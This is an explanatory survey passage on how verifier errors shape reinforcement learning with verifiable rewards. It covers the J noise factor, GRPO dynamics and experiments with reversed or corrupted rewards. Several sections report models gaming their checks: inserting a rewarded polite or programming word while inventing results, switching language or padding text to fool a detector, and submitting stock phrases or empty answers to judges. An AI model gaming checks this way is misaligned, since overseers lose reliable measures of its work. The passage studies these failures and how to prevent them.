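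*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. This and the previous finding can both be true, despite the apparent contradiction, because stronger models also produce fewer wrong outputs. Suppose a check passes 90% of correct answers from either of two models. The weak model is right 50% of the time and the check passes 5% of its errors, while the strong model is right 90% of the time and the check passes 20% of its errors. Then 2.4% of the strong model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 5.3% of the weak model's.

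### Rewarding answers that pass

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model writes several answers to the same question, and a check gives each one a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't. The training program then adjusts the model to make answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If all the answers pass, or none does, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

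Random errors weaken this signal by a factor of $J$, the recall minus the false-alarm rate. With $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, as before:

1. A right answer passes with probability $1-f$, which is also its average reward.
2. A wrong answer passes with probability $1-r$.
3. The average advantage of a right answer is therefore $(1-f) - (1-r) = r - f = J$. With a perfect check it would be 1.

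For the check with a 5% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, $J$ is 0.85. Subtracting the group average doesn't change the gap between right and wrong answers. A common training method, GRPO, also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$. In an idealized model of GRPO, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how the share $p$ of wrong answers to a question changes during training:

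$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers become rarer, and the errors only slow this down. If $J$ is zero, training has no direction. If $J$ is negative, the model learns to give wrong answers. The formula also implies that a model that never gets a question right ($p = 1$) can't start learning it, however good the check is.

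Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and adding random errors to the unit tests' verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

| $J$ | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
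| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results change direction where the theory predicts. The runs ended after 1,410 steps with noisy training still behind clean training, so they don't confirm that noisy training eventually catches up.

At a $J$ of 0.3, misses did more harm than false alarms. The formula can explain this through $\sigma$. When 87% of the answers to a question are wrong, a check that flags 70% of right answers gives few rewards, so its rewards vary less than those from a check that passes 70% of wrong answers. Dividing by $\sigma$ therefore makes its signal about 2.3 times as strong. Late in training, the theory predicts that false alarms do more harm, because errors disappear faster without them. Rad and colleagues cite this prediction as support for their result, but it contradicts that result.

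### How much noise a model can tolerate

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for every answer to a random 40% of the questions, so wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. Qwen-2.5-7B still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. Reversing 40% of rewards gives a $J$ of 0.2, so the theory predicts some learning. Training failed at 50%, where $J$ is zero.

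But in another experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded common reasoning phrases without looking at the answers, and the model still reached a peak of 70.2% before its answers became too long and its score fell. This suggests that the model needed little help from the check. They conclude that training mostly brought out abilities the model already had. So the 72.0% doesn't show that a model could learn something new from such noisy rewards.

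The choice of model and test may also matter. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that gains from noisy or random rewards on Qwen2.5 models don't carry over to Llama or OLMo. One possible reason is that the Qwen models saw the test problems in training. Gupta and Joshi report that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from part of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

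Other results were worse:

- Llama-3.1-8B tolerated noise poorly in Lv and colleagues' tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, its training collapsed with 30% of the rewards reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4.
- In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted. The same models did worse on graph problems once the share reached 50%, and so did Llama on mathematics and science.
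- *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of noise. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, and with 20 to 30% wrong, the loss was already measurable.

The last of these studies took its wrong labels from a model's mistakes, while Lv and colleagues reversed rewards at random. Gupta and Joshi think this difference explains why the two studies reached such different conclusions.

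### Misses that a model can exploit

A model can't learn to trigger a check's random errors. But if the check always passes a certain kind of bad output, training makes that kind of output more common, so the miss rate rises and the $J$ a developer measured at the start no longer applies.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always check correctly. They added errors to the check, trained two models with it, and tested them on 500 new sums. Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2%.

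| Error built into the check | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Flags a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Flags right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer with a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer with a certain word related to programming | 0.6% | 2.0% |

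Both words were irrelevant to whether the sum was right, but the models learned different habits from them. They put the polite word at the start and then mostly calculated correctly. Soon almost every answer earned a reward, so the rewards no longer favoured right answers and the models stopped improving. With the programming word, they learned to write something that looked like code and invent its result instead of calculating correctly, and accuracy fell below its starting point.

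To predict which phrases are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues checked whether the untrained model's answers containing a phrase were right more or less often than its other answers to the same question. They trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases. Phrases that were common at the start caused a collapse if they were associated with wrong answers, and stopped progress at a lower level if they were associated with right ones. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers usually faded away.

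The initial miss rate was a poor predictor of how well training would end. A check that accepted near misses in only one direction, either too high or too low, passed fewer wrong answers at first than one that accepted both. But training with the one-sided check ended worse, probably because its rewards pushed the model consistently in that direction.

Whether a miss is exploitable depends on the model as well as the check. Even a small tolerance can be exploitable. Another model, which already followed instructions well, stopped improving when the check accepted answers within one part in 10,000, the same tolerance as the cascade checker that Xin audited. Wider tolerances caused a collapse. But this model never used the programming word, so that loophole did no harm.

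These errors were artificial, but real judges have failed in similar ways. Gupta and Joshi cite a case from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* in which a judge rewarded a stock opening phrase, and eventually 94% of the model's outputs consisted of that phrase. In another study they cite, training against a judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers. The other five runs used the same judge and didn't collapse, so one successful run is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

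Not every systematic miss leads to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models with ordinary test suites that pass some wrong programs. The misses didn't become more common in training, and Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on new problems hardly changed. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. The results may have stayed stable because each weak test lets through a different bug, so the model has no single trick to learn. A bug that passed the tests for many tasks could be much more dangerous.

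### What false alarms cost in training

False alarms mostly slow training down, because the checker rejects right answers that the model could have learned from. They can also lower the model's final score. According to Gupta and Joshi, models in the TinyV experiments scored 51.8% with the rule-based checker and 54.5% when a second model corrected its false alarms.

A model can also learn to avoid false alarms by changing how it writes. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues' check flagged every correct answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the text. Both models then got better at arithmetic, so the result counts as a delay rather than a failure, although it would be a failure for someone who needs an answer in English.

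A model can't avoid some false alarms by changing its answers. If a check flags every answer in one subject, the model can't improve in that subject. The judge that rejected half of the right answers to hard problems would have a milder effect of the same kind, since it would remove rewards where the model has most to learn.

### Remedies and their limits

If a developer knows the check's error rates, a formula can correct the rewards on average:

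$$\text{corrected reward} = \frac{\text{reward} - (1-r)}{J}.$$

For the check with 5% misses and 10% false alarms, the corrected reward is 1.12 for a pass and −0.06 for a flag. Right answers then receive 1 on average, and wrong ones receive 0. This is Rogan and Gladen's correction again, with the same weakness when $J$ is small. GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel the correction, so the developer has to apply it after those steps. Egashira and colleagues point out that it then amounts to changing the learning rate.

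A second version of the correction needs only the false-alarm rate. As Gupta and Joshi describe it, Cai and colleagues estimated this rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small model. With artificial false alarms that depended on the answer's format, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, it added only 1.2 to 2.8 points, and it failed on wrong labels taken from a model's own mistakes. Nobody has tested either version against an exploitable miss.

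Replacing the check can help, but a more accurate one isn't always safer. Egashira and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which model judges were more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers, but were easier to exploit and led to worse results after training. Developers can also train a judge to resist known tricks. Gupta and Joshi report that this prevented all the collapses in the study with empty answers, but a new search still found tricks that made the improved judge accept 9 to 31% of wrong answers.

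Another remedy is to use an accurate but resource-intensive check for some of the training steps. Egashira and colleagues found that using it in one of every ten steps was enough to let models keep improving despite the polite word or the near misses. Preventing the collapse from the programming word required using it in every second step. Even then, the models usually kept using the rewarded word and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. This is a good result if only the final number matters, but the remedy requires an accurate check, which many tasks don't have.

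For code, repairing the tests may take less work. Gupta and Joshi report that an audit of 16 sample programs per task could predict where tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the undeserved rewards.

### Low misses or a high J?

Researchers disagree about which checks to prefer for training. Plesner and colleagues, as cited by Gupta and Joshi, advise developers to keep misses low so that answers that pass are right. Gupta and Joshi contrast this with Rad and colleagues' advice to maximize $J$, even if that allows more misses. Rad and colleagues also warn that misses are especially dangerous, so the two sides are closer than this contrast suggests.

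The advice can still lead to different choices. Suppose check C passes 1% of wrong answers and flags 60% of right ones, while check D passes 10% of wrong answers and flags 10% of right ones. The table also shows what happens if a model is right 5% of the time and a program samples from it until an answer passes.

| | Check C | Check D |
|---|---|---|
| $J$ | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 32% | 68% |
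| Average samples until a pass | 34 | 7 |

C is better for choosing an answer if generating samples takes little compute. For training with random errors, D's larger $J$ is an advantage, because C would reject most of the right answers.

Experiments with random errors gave mixed results on whether misses or false alarms do more harm. Misses did more harm in Rad and colleagues' code experiment, and for Qwen in the arithmetic experiment. False alarms did more harm for OLMo, where flagging half of the right answers lowered performance by 13.5 points and passing half of the wrong ones lowered it by only 6.1. Gupta and Joshi also cite a check for which only 25 to 39% of the answers it passed were right. Using it to weight answers in a vote still improved training, but using it to discard answers did harm.

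The evidence on exploitable misses is much more one-sided. A miss that the model could learn to trigger reduced accuracy to almost nothing, while even the check that rejected all English answers only delayed learning. A developer should therefore look for exploitable misses first and use $J$ to compare the checks that remain. A high $J$ before training doesn't rule out exploitable misses, because a check that misses very few errors at the start can still cause a complete collapse. During training, the developer can compare the rewards with a trusted check's results on a sample of answers. If the rewards keep rising while accuracy on the sample doesn't, the model has probably found a miss.
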